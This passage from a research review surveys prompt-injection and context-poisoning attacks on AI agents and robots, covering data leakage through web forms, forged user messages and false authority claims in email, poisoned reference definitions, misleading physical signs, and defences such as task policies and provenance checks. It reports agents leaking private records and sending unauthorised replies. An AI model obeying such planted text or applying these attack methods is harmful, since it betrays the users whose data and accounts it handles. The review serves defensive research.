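An air gap doesn't protect withheld data if the model on the outside can fetch it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents a short summary of the information a task needed, with one required item left out. The agents could still reach the user's other records, for example through an account on a shopping site. The attacker ran the website and controlled only its form, which asked for the missing item and suggested that further details would be helpful. Many agents searched for the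 item, read other private records in the process and entered some of what they found. The rate of unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37% across six main models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This figure depends on a strict definition that counts filling in any optional field as unauthorised. The missing item still had a large effect in some cases. When Claude Haiku 4.5 returned a product, its disclosure score was 58.1% with the item missing and 0% with a complete summary. In the job application, three models made up an email address instead of searching for the real one. They revealed nothing private but failed the task.

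Cheong and colleagues also compared two defences. When they told the agents which sources to use and to leave other fields blank, disclosures still occurred in 77% of completed tasks, and only 30% of tasks succeeded. A check that removed unauthorised content just before the agent submitted the form eliminated more than 96% of disclosures without lowering the success rate further.

### From limiting data to limiting actions

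Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype Conseca, which writes a policy for each task from trusted input, applies the same separation to actions. The policy states whether the task permits each command the agent could use, what conditions the command's arguments must meet, and why. For example, if Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy may allow it to send only messages that are from Alice, go to addresses at her company, and have "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting emails.

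If the policy blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. Tsai and Bagdasarian attribute the loss of two completed tasks out of 14 to bans on steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary in it. Their basic agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, could not find another way. An agent running on a newer model might recover more often.

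Conseca judges each command in isolation, which makes some policies too loose. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent her money last week. Nobody knows the recipient or the amount until the agent reads the list of transactions, so a policy written beforehand must allow payments to anyone or to no one.

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this by letting a policy refer to what the agent has already done and read. For the refund, the policy would require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow it to pay only someone who had sent money in the past week, and only the same amount. An outsider may be able to add an entry to the list by sending the user a dollar, but he cannot change the rule, so the most he can gain under it is his dollar back.

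Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" with the address of a web page, don't say what the tasks are. For these, Sapien's policy at first permits the agent only to read that page. The policy writer then receives the page's contents and writes rules for the tasks listed there. Outside text can therefore influence the policy, but only if it comes from a source the user has named. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has in effect made the page part of her request. However, an attacker who can edit the page can add his own tasks.

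Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, which has 97 mostly short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones. Most security tests plant malicious text and count how often the agent obeys it. They instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any series of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. This method doesn't count the model's own resistance as a defense, but it does assume that the policy writer is uncompromised. The table compares Sapien with a simpler policy that only lists which tools the agent may use.

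| Test | Attacks blocked by tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien | Tasks completed with Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% | 1 to 5 fewer than with no policy, out of 97 |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | 32% | 65% | Within 4% of the rate with no policy |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 23–35% | 63–85% | 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 |

Tiffany and colleagues describe the tool list as Conseca-style, but Conseca also restricts the details of each command, so it would probably have blocked more attacks.

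Sapien slightly reduced the number of completed tasks but made tasks take much longer. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548. On AgentDojo, the averages for the four models ranged from 66 to 144 seconds, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy. Some tasks failed because the policy writer had to predict data it had no access to. In one, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", which was listed in the database as "London Luxury", so the policy blocked a legitimate action.

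The Toolathlon attacks were harder to stop because they misused tools that the task required. In one, the agent had to summarise feedback on a job candidate, and the attacker wanted it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation. The policy can specify which file the agent writes, but checking whether the summary is faithful requires judging its meaning. Sapien can use a language model for this, but under the tests' assumptions, an attacker could deceive any model that read untrusted text. Attacks that depended on meaning made up more than 80% of those that got past Sapien on both benchmarks.

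### When the task depends on an untrusted message

AirGapAgent, Conseca and Sapien decide what is allowed mainly from the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this cannot work for every task. Prompt injection means planting text that makes an agent act for an attacker. The objection deserves attention partly because Bagdasarian helped build all three systems.

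Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is genuine, so it can't disregard every claim in an email, but if it believes all such claims it will pay fraudsters. A user who asks the agent to deal with her refund requests has not told it which of them are genuine, and she may not know.

To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of professional emails, with the emails in each pair differing in a single clause. The clause was a false claim that someone had already authorised the user's assistant to reply in one email, and a neutral remark in the other, such as that an automated reply would be fine. The user had either authorised the assistant to reply or asked it only to read and summarise, in which case it should send nothing.

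The table shows how often two models sent an email. SecAlign is a version of LLaMA 3.3 with extra training to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false authority | Reply authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97–98% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | Nearly 100% |

Both models failed badly, mostly by replying when the user had asked only for a summary. They did this whether or not the email claimed any authority, and false claims of authority raised the failure rate by only three or four percentage points. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have taught it to resist certain patterns of wording, which these emails did not contain.

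They also tested two filters that look for prompt injection. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the false claims from the neutral clauses, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are unsurprising because the filters received only the email, which did not show what the user had authorised. A filter of this kind therefore cannot replace a check against the user's request.

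Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, did much better at first. The prepared emails made it send an unauthorised reply in only one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another copy of the model revise the emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and this succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the agent treated as a real instruction. The successful emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

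These rates apply to an unusually exposed agent. Its instructions were to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. It also had no way to check whether the user had written the forged message. The ability to search her sent mail might have let it find out.

Clearer instructions from the user reduced unapproved messages in a further test, which involved no deception. A colleague's email contained one request that the agent could carry out and another that required messaging an outsider without the user's approval. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed her approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%.

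### Does the argument prove "always"?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their title with a short proof. It has the same form as the case of the honest and the lying visitor outside the resident's door, but it also covers agents that act only some of the time. In one situation, the refund is legitimate, and in the other, an attacker has produced the same email. Let p be the probability that the agent pays when it sees this email, which is the same in both situations. So

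P(pays the attacker) + P(refuses the honest sender) = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that pays 30% of the time will fall for 30% of the attacks in which a third party misdescribes the conversation, and refuse 70% of the equivalent honest requests. Because these two error rates always add up to 100%, at least one of them must be 50% or more.

The proof is correct, but it does not establish "always", because it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not shown this for every deployment. That depends on what the attacker can fake and what the agent can verify. For example, if the agent pays only refunds that appear in a trusted approval system, an email alone cannot trigger a refund. They argue informally that such pairs will remain common because attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations, while each method of verification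 covers only some of them. This argument is persuasive for an assistant with access to a person's whole digital life, but much less so for one that handles a single kind of request.

The proof also allows for an agent that never pays based on an email alone. With p = 0, the attack always fails, but the agent also refuses every honest request of this type. An agent in this position must therefore either let some attacks succeed or refuse some legitimate requests. AirGapAgent and Conseca refuse some legitimate requests and leave the user or the developer to deal with those refusals.

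How bad this is depends on how often each situation arises and what each error costs. Suppose that one in 50 emails claiming an approval is false, that paying a false claim costs $400, and that refusing an honest one costs $5 in delay. The average cost per email is then:

always pay: 0.02 × 400 = $8.00

always refuse: 0.98 × 5 = $4.90

The agent could also ask the user, which the proof treats as a form of verification. If asking costs $1 of her time and she wrongly approves a quarter of the false claims, the average cost is 1 + 0.02 × 0.25 × 400 = $3.00. These numbers are invented. A user asked too many questions will start approving everything, and attackers would send more false claims to an agent known to pay. But the calculation shows that an option can have a fairly low average cost even when no option is perfect.

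The email-pair experiments provide little evidence for the impossibility argument because the agent did not face this dilemma in them. When the user had asked only for a summary, sending a reply was wrong whether or not the email's claims were true. A Conseca-style policy written from the request for a summary would presumably have forbidden sending, and all of these attacks, including the forged messages, would then have failed. The high success rates show how easily attacks divert current models from the user's request, a failure that a fixed policy can correct.

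A fair test of the argument would need tasks in which the right action depends on a claim in an untrusted message. It would also need true and false versions of the claim, and realistic records for the agent to consult. Even then, the agent could use a record to verify the claim only if the attacker had not corrupted that record too.

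## False reference documents in document release and incident response

Many organisations mark files and security alerts with codes that they define in separate reference documents. An agent that handles them must look up a code to tell which rule applies. Someone who can add a document to the reference collection may therefore be able to change the agent's judgement without touching the rules, the facts of the case or the agent's training and memory. The attacker adds a false definition to the observation x, the classifier f assigns the wrong label c = f(x), and the agent applies the correct policy to the wrong category.

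Wu, Chang and Yan (2026), in *Poisoned into Action*, tested this attack in two invented workflows.

### Two workflows with fixed rules

In the document-release workflow, the agent can send a document unchanged, send a sanitised version, or refuse. The policy forbids releasing any document to a recipient without an active agreement. A recipient with an agreement may receive the original of a public document, but only an approved sanitised version of a restricted one.

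In the incident-response workflow, the agent must escalate an incident as urgent if someone is currently stealing data or an intruder has definitely compromised a critical machine. It must queue other suspicious incidents for investigation, and it may close only harmless incidents.

The agent receives some trusted facts, such as whether the agreement is active and whether the machine is critical. It sees the type of document or event only as a made-up code, or marker, which the reference documents explain. The policy, the trusted facts and the three permitted actions stay the same throughout.

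Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, makes the choice. It receives a description of the situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option but no text. TypeSafe's founder wrote that it "can't hallucinate" (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Jev cannot return an action that isn't on the list, but it can still choose the wrong one from the list. Its answers can also change when a request is repeated. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites a test in which this happened to 4 of 510 labels.

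Wu and colleagues therefore ran each task three times in every condition. With ten tasks in each of the two workflows, this gave 60 trials per condition, and the whole study took 1,659 model calls. The 20 tasks were synthetic, and the researchers had already used them to develop the experiment. All the calls went to one version of Jev within about 15 minutes. The results show how such an attack can work, but not how often it would succeed in a real company.

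### Wrong decisions, wrong executions and violations

A simple program, which has no access to the right answer, carries out whatever action Jev chooses. Another program then inspects the saved result. Wu and colleagues can therefore distinguish a wrong decision, which is only a choice, from a wrong execution, which changes something, and from a security violation, which leaves the system in a forbidden state. In the incident workflow, the forbidden state is an incident handled with less urgency than it requires. In the release workflow, it is an inbox containing a version of a document that the recipient is not allowed to have.

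| True event | Jev's choice | Carried out? | Wrong decision | Wrong execution | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Escalate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data theft | Investigate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data theft | Investigate | No, a safeguard blocks it | Yes | No | No |

Escalating a harmless event is a restrictive error that takes some staff time, while leaving a data theft in the ordinary queue is a permissive error. The last row looks better in this scoring than it would in practice, because the theft continues while nobody acts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a delay may be harmful.

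### Where the attacker can write

The attacker's text took four forms: a neutral note, an unverified recommendation, a false interpretation of the marker, and an explicit command to take the corresponding action. Wu and colleagues placed each form in three channels: a note in the description of the current case, a document appended to the references, and the developer's own instructions. The table gives the number of wrong executions out of 60.

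| Attacker's text | Case description | Appended document | Developer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False interpretation | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Explicit command | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The ten errors in the case description came from four incident tasks. None was a violation, so the agent must have overreacted each time. Overreaction might help someone who wants to overwhelm the response team with false alarms, but it would not help a thief who wants to go unnoticed.

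A false interpretation in the developer's instructions misled Jev every time, and 30 of the 60 errors were security violations. But an attacker who can edit those instructions could presumably rewrite the policy too, so we can infer little from this result about attackers who can only add documents. More interestingly, an explicit command in the same privileged place worked only three times, all on one task. The false definition was probably more effective because the model could reach the wrong result while following its policy, without having to depart from it as the command required. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

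### False interpretations compared with explicit commands

For documents, the study doesn't establish that false interpretations are more dangerous than commands, because neither caused an error. Wu and colleagues planned this comparison and two others in advance, and none of the three produced a statistically significant difference. The absence of errors also doesn't rule out risk. If each of the 20 tasks counts as one independent trial, an attack that worked 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never succeeding.

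Wu and colleagues also reanalysed older results from 590 tasks. The agent made 12 wrong executions with no attack, 8 when the added text directly urged an action, and 18 when the text gave a false interpretation. The gap between 8 and 18 is suggestive, but the increase from 12 to 18 could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments show that commands often fail. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) gave the same version of Jev 510 cases in which a tool's output contained a malicious instruction. Jev chose the attacker's action in 1.8% of them. Adding a phrase that told Jev to ignore earlier instructions reduced the rate to 0%. An automated search through 24 variations of each attack, guided by Jev's probabilities, raised the rate only to 3.5%.

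*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) reports a related contrast in GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, which sorted records of network activity. Intruders can write parts of these records themselves, for example by choosing the username in a login attempt. Direct orders to disregard the instructions never made the model label a malicious record as harmless, but false claims that someone in authority had cleared the record did so in 68% of cases. The rate fell to 15% when the instructions stated that the parts intruders can write were untrusted data. It was 33% when the model also had to choose from fixed labels, so this added restriction didn't help. Like a false definition, a forged clearance misstates the situation instead of giving an order.

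The documents in *Poisoned into Action* had fixed wording, and an attacker who can test different wordings may succeed much more often. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) added natural-looking background sentences to questions that Jev had answered correctly. The sentences contained no command and were meant to leave the right answer unchanged. A single neutral sentence moved Jev to a preselected wrong answer in 2.2% of cases. With up to 64 attempts per question, guided by Jev's probabilities, the figure was 61.4%. Human judges reviewed a sample of successful additions from four systems and found 91.6% to be natural and free of anything that changed the right answer.

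The 61.4% isn't directly comparable with Wu and Lim's 3.5%. Xu and colleagues counted a success if any one attempt worked, while Wu and Lim required the chosen attack to work in at least three of five fresh calls. The tasks and search methods also differed. But the higher figure is a strong reason not to treat the low rates in *Poisoned into Action* as an upper limit.

### From the collection to the model

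A false document has no effect unless the agent reads it, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether a search would retrieve one. They added a false document to the collection and let an ordinary word-matching search select the four passages that Jev would see. The document reached Jev in all 60 trials and caused five wrong executions across three incident tasks. All five were security violations in which incidents that needed urgent escalation went into the ordinary investigation queue.

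Wu and colleagues had also written a companion document to help the false one rank well in the search, but it didn't help. With both documents in the collection, the false one reached Jev in 57 trials and caused one violation.

Jev's confidence score was between 0.19 and 0.29 in all six of these cases, so an application that refused to act below a modest threshold would have stopped every one. A modest threshold would not have stopped the attack through the developer's instructions, where half of the wrong decisions had a confidence of at least 0.8. The search in *JevOut* also produced wrong answers with a probability of 0.7 or more for 45% of the questions. A confidence threshold is therefore a simple defence against clumsy attacks, but it works poorly against an attacker who can see the scores.

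### What correct evidence adds

An obvious remedy is to make sure the agent also sees the correct definition. To measure how much this helps, Wu and colleagues chose the four passages themselves, varying whether the correct reference was present and whether the attacker's passage was false or neutral. The table gives the number of wrong executions out of 120.

| Attacker's passage | Correct reference absent | Correct reference present |
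|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 0 |
| False | 119 | 55 |

With the false passage present, the correct reference cut errors from 119 to 55. It also cut errors from 60 to 0 when there was no attack, because without it Jev had no information about what the marker meant and was wrong half the time. Much of the improvement under attack therefore comes from giving the model information it needed anyway, rather than from protection against the attack.

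The difference between the rows shows the attack's effect. The false passage added 59 errors (49.2 percentage points) without the correct reference and 55 (45.8 points) with it, so the reference seems to reduce the attack's effect by about 3.3 points. This comparison was also planned, and its 95% interval runs from a 26.7-point reduction to a 20-point increase, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the reference reduces the attack's effect at all.

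This way of counting may understate the reference's benefit. Without the reference, only 60 answers were correct before the attack, so the false passage could add at most 60 errors. It left no correct answers, since the one trial that wasn't an error produced no valid answer. With the reference, 120 answers were correct before the attack, which turned 55 of them (46%) into errors. By this measure, correct evidence more than halved the attack's success rate. However, the 60 correct answers without the reference were presumably default choices that happened to be right, and those may be easy to overturn. The table shows that robustness doesn't account for the whole drop from 119 errors to 55, but it does not show that the reference gives no protection.

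The false definition misled Jev nearly half the time even when the correct one was also shown, compared with five errors in 60 when the search chose the passages. One possible reason for the difference is that the search could return several correct entries. In one logged case, Jev saw two passages that gave the marker's true meaning and one from the attacker that suggested a harmless meaning. All three carried the same low-trust label, so Jev could judge them only by their content.

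### Rerunning the decision without each source

The defence that Wu and colleagues tested asks whether the decision depends on any single source that the organisation has little reason to trust. It uses a trusted register, which the model never sees, of who supplied each document. The steps are:

1. Jev chooses an action, a₀, from the passages that the search returned.
2. For each low-trust source s among those passages, the system removes all of that source's documents from the collection, searches again and asks Jev again. This gives an action a_s.
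3. The system carries out a₀ only if every a_s is valid and equal to a₀.

If one false document has changed the answer from "escalate" to "investigate", removing its source should change it back. The answers with and without that source then differ, so the system does nothing.

Wu and colleagues tested this on clean collections and on collections that contained the false document and its companion. The repaired version in the table corrects a flaw in the original rule.

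| Collection and rule | Correct executions | Wrong executions | No execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, original rule | 44 | 0 | 16 |
| Clean, repaired rule | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Attacked, no defence | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacked, either rule | 49 | 0 | 11 |

The defence blocked the only wrong execution, but it also blocked ten correct ones. Blocking one error is little evidence that the defence works, since a rule that blocked 11 of the 60 decisions at random would have had an 18% chance of doing the same. The condition with the false document alone would have been a better test because it produced five violations.

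The flaw accounted for 12 of the 16 refusals on clean collections. In those trials, the search had returned nothing from a low-trust source, so there was nothing to remove and no second answer to compare. The original rule treated the missing comparison as a failed one. The repaired rule lets the system act when the register shows that no low-trust source is involved. This raised the number of correct executions on clean collections from 44 to 56 of 60 without additional model calls.

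The remaining refusals may be harder to eliminate. If only one low-trust source explains a marker correctly, Jev has to guess when that source is removed, and the new answer may differ from the correct original. The rule can't distinguish this case from one where the decision depends on a single dishonest source.

An attacker might also defeat the rule by supplying the same false definition under two names. If the system removed either source, the other would still mislead Jev, and the answers could agree on the wrong action. In a related test, Wu and colleagues registered the false document and its companion first as one source and then as two. Removing the single source restored the clean request in all 60 trials, but removing either of the two separate sources never did. The defence let through and blocked the same decisions in both versions, so the last planned comparison also showed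 no difference. However, the companion contained no false definition of its own, so the experiment did not test the same false definition supplied by two sources.

A plain confidence threshold did almost as well as the original rule and needs no extra calls. Wu and colleagues set the threshold to allow the same 44 clean executions as the rule. Under attack, the threshold allowed 46 correct executions and the rule allowed 49, and neither allowed a wrong one.

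Other defences that separate sources would struggle with these tasks for a similar reason. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a method that divides the retrieved passages into groups, obtains an answer from each group and combines the answers. A few false passages can then affect only a few answers, which makes it possible to prove that some results are safe. But if only one or two passages explain a marker, most groups contain nothing useful. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) removes each untrusted passage in turn, measures how much less likely the proposed action becomes, and treats a passage as suspect if it influences the action more than the user's request does. In the two workflows, the user asks the agent only to interpret the marker and apply the policy, so a correct definition should have more influence than the request, and the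 method might well flag it.

### Auditing the evidence behind an action

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that a policy written from trusted input alone can't handle, such as paying an electricity bill when only the bill gives the amount and the account. ARGUS therefore lets documents influence an action, but checks whether the right parts of them support it.

As the agent works, ARGUS records which text led to which step. A language model divides each new document into passages and marks any that conflict with the task or make claims that earlier evidence doesn't support. The agent can still read the marked passages. Before the agent does anything that changes the outside world, ARGUS traces each detail of the action, such as the account number, back to the passages it came from. If a detail rests on a marked passage, ARGUS checks whether the unmarked passages alone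 would justify it. ARGUS also checks that the action stays within the user's original request. If either check fails, it blocks the action and tells the agent what to verify.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 40 tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging, and subjected each task to eight types of attack. Both the agent and the checks used GPT-4o-mini. The table compares ARGUS with two other defences. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and compares the resulting actions. DRIFT derives an expected plan from the request and checks the agent against it.

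| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks with a blocked action, without attack | Token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | – | 1.00× |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 1.27× |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 7.5% | 2.88× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 1.24× |

MELON stopped slightly more attacks than ARGUS, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it. With ARGUS, the agent completed two fewer of the 40 ordinary tasks than with no defence. Under attack, however, it completed only 34.1% of its tasks with ARGUS, compared with 38.4% with no defence. ARGUS prevented most of the harm, but an attacker could still stop the agent from completing its tasks.

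The type of attack closest to a false context makes the agent accept an invented condition and follow the wrong branch of its task. No type of attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time against ARGUS, but this type succeeded 47.5% of the time when Weng and colleagues removed the component that marks unsupported passages. Most of the protection against false context therefore comes from a language model's judgement about which claims have support, and an attacker can try to mislead that judgement too.

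Weng and colleagues tested this by giving attackers the full design of ARGUS and a record of how it had handled each earlier attack. The rewritten attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time overall and 15% of the time when they arrived as messages from another agent. These rates are encouraging, but each rewritten attack had only one scored attempt. The search in *JevOut* shows how much repeated attempts can raise the success rate, though against a different kind of system.

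ARGUS refused 7.5% of ordinary tasks, and the source-exclusion rule refused 6.7% of ordinary trials after the repair. The models and tasks are too different for these rates to show which method is better. Both methods also need other evidence to compare with the false document. Weng and colleagues describe a forged invoice that was the only source for the payee's account number. Every detail of the payment traced back to the invoice and nothing contradicted it, so ARGUS let the payment through. Similarly, Jev never chose the right action when it saw a false definition without the correct one.

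Weng and colleagues recommend signed records and checks on who issued a document. These measures would suit the marker codes well. An organisation defines its own codes and rarely changes them, so it could keep the definitions with the policy, where outsiders cannot edit them. The measures would help less with an invoice from a new supplier, which has to come from outside, because a signature proves only who sent it.

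## Signs and staged scenes that mislead robots

A forged document misleads an agent only if the agent retrieves it, but a robot's camera records whatever is in front of it. Anyone who can enter a room can put up a notice or move a chair, and what the robot should do can depend on such details. For example, telling the care robot to fetch a trolley from the corridor is safe unless a resident is leaning on the trolley.

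Whether an instruction is safe depends on the scene in which the robot carries it out, which researchers call situational safety. Many recent robots plan their actions with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. This model also acts as the context classifier f. Its observation x consists of the camera image and the instruction, and its label c is in effect "safe to proceed" or "unsafe".

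### Markers that change a safety judgement

*SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) tested whether simple visual cues can change this label while the real hazard stays the same. In one example, a robot has to put the items on a counter into a glass jar. The items are sweets in one picture and laundry detergent pods in the other, where the jar is meant for children.

Their benchmark has 60 such pairs of synthetic images, and they also used 67 pairs from MSSBench, an older benchmark. They added coloured circles, stickers or patches of noise to the images, or changed the prompt. Most of these cues were easy to see, unlike imperceptible perturbations.

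The table shows results on MSSBench for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Any answer that warned of a risk counts as a refusal, even if it warned of the wrong risk.

| Markers on the image | Unsafe scenes refused | Real hazard named | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| White circles | 41.8% | 19.4% | 14.9% |
| Red circles | 73.1% | 28.4% | 38.8% |
| Attacker's markers | 83.6% | 0.0% | 80.6% |

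Red circles on the relevant objects made the model more cautious, but in most of its refusals it still failed to identify the real hazard. White circles in the same places had much less effect, so the model was probably responding to red's association with danger as well as to the circles' location.

The attacker in the last row was a program that automatically placed misleading markers to hide real hazards and suggest false ones. It made the model refuse most safe scenes, a restrictive error, but did not make it carry out dangerous instructions more often. The model missed every real hazard but still refused, usually because of one that wasn't there. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, refused 94.0% of safe scenes under the same attack.

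Permissive errors were harder to produce. On the new benchmark, a sticker marking the scene as dangerous raised the larger model's refusals of safe scenes from 23.3% to 91.7%. A sticker marking it as safe lowered refusals of unsafe scenes only from 86.7% to 85.0%, a difference of one scene. Patches of noise lowered those refusals to 65.0%, though part of that drop may come from answers in which the model couldn't make out the object.

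Markers also helped less when their locations weren't known in advance and a second model had to choose them. The smaller model's refusal rate on unsafe MSSBench scenes rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, while the larger model's fell from 31.3% to 25.0%.

Commercial models from 2025 also responded to markers. GPT-5 named the real hazard in 70.1% of unsafe MSSBench scenes when given circles and a prompt to look at them, up from 44.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals rose from 26.9% to 61.2% in unsafe scenes and from 20.9% to 49.3% in safe ones, but it named the real hazard hardly more often. Hinojosa and colleagues ran the automated attack only on the Qwen models.

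### Judgements that use only the image or only the request

A model may refuse a request in an unsafe scene without having connected the scene with the instruction. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines five public tests of situational safety and finds that a classifier could do well on each without making that connection. In the MSSBench data it uses, 578 images each appear with several requests but always keep the same label, so a classifier can ignore the request.

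They then paired the same photographs with both harmless and harmful requests, so the image alone could not show which requests were harmful. But the wording now did. A simple classifier scored 0.96 when each request came with a blank grey picture and 0.94 when it came with the real photograph, where guessing would score 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues designed groups of four cases so that a classifier couldn't succeed by using only the image or only the request. Each group combines two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A classifier that sees only the image has to give both requests about the hazardous scene the same score, so it can pick out the unsafe case at most half the time. A classifier that sees only the request has the same limit because it can't distinguish the two scenes.

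Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of two vision-language models picked out the unsafe case in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups, so those states contain the information needed for a correct judgement. The experiment did not measure whether the models use this information when they answer. The classifiers still scored 93.0% and 85.9% when the researchers encoded the image and the request separately and joined the results afterwards, so most of this success does not require the model itself to combine the image and the request.

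The new benchmark in *SAVeS* appears to have a similar weakness, because it pairs each image with only one instruction. A model that refused whenever detergent pods were visible would pass the test for that image, but it would also refuse to put the pods safely away. Such shortcuts matter for security because an attacker needs to falsify only the image to fool a classifier that relies on it alone, while a classifier that relies only on the request cannot detect that the scene has become dangerous.

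### Readable signs that redirect robots and vehicles

The sticker marking a scene as safe had little effect, but nobody had tailored it to the model. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed signs against particular models, and these worked much better. They assume an attacker who cannot touch the robot or its software but can place a sign in the camera's view, knows the robot's task and standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand.

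The attacks targeted a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a driving system at a pedestrian crossing, a drone system searching for a police car, and a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle in its way. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, without and with a sign. The images in the first three rows were not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
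|---|---|---|
| Choosing a safe roof | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

InternVL made many of these mistakes even without a sign, so the attack's success rates against it overstate the sign's effect. In the driving task, the sign raised InternVL's error rate by only about 18 percentage points.

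For the real vehicle, Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and photographed them with the vehicle's camera in different positions and lighting. The rates measure wrong commands, not collisions. In a separate simulation of a complete landing, the drone chose the dangerous roof in 92% of runs with a sign and in no runs without one.

GPT-4o's explanations show that it could recognise a hazard and still misjudge the context. In one case it recognised the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled the driving system, so bystanders may not understand a sign that the robot can read.

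Less carefully prepared notes can work too. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed 20 different printed notes, one at a time, on the table of a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables. In tests on photographs of the table, the notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Models that followed a note nearly always mentioned it in their reasoning, but models also sometimes mentioned a note without following it.

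### Why robots cannot ignore every sign

One defence is to make the robot ignore any text it sees. Samarakoon and colleagues tried a warning in the prompt, a second check of the plan by the same model, and a filter that masks text in the image. All three made the attacks substantially less effective, but they may also prevent a robot from doing tasks that depend on labels, such as a care robot reading the name on a medicine box before delivering it.

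Burbano and colleagues raise the same objection for vehicles, which must respond to road workers holding signs. Authentication could help in a household, where the robot can know in advance who may give it instructions, but it would help little on a public street or in a disaster zone. They suggest filters, safety training and provable defences as future work but test none of them. In their view, the robot ultimately has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, surroundings and mission.

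In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem trust boundary confusion. The same instruction to turn may lead a car around a roadblock or off a cliff. Ignoring a genuine warning is also a permissive error.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both helpful and misleading signs. The models either missed helpful signs or followed harmful ones, and six existing defences caused robots to ignore too many helpful signs. The researchers' defence separates perception from decision-making and assesses how reliable each sign is. It preserved more than 95% of helpful signs and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

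This is much better than masking all text, but it can work only if something, such as a visible cliff, distinguishes the false sign from a true one. When a false notice fits the scene, there is no such clue, as with the lying visitor's report, and dividing the work among several models doesn't add evidence.

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the authority the robot gives the sign's text. The camera works and the model reads the sign correctly, so better perception would not help. The robot needs rules about who may issue an instruction and what that instruction may change. Only five of the 61 defence studies in the survey covered this kind of attack.

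### A dangerous scene with no false message

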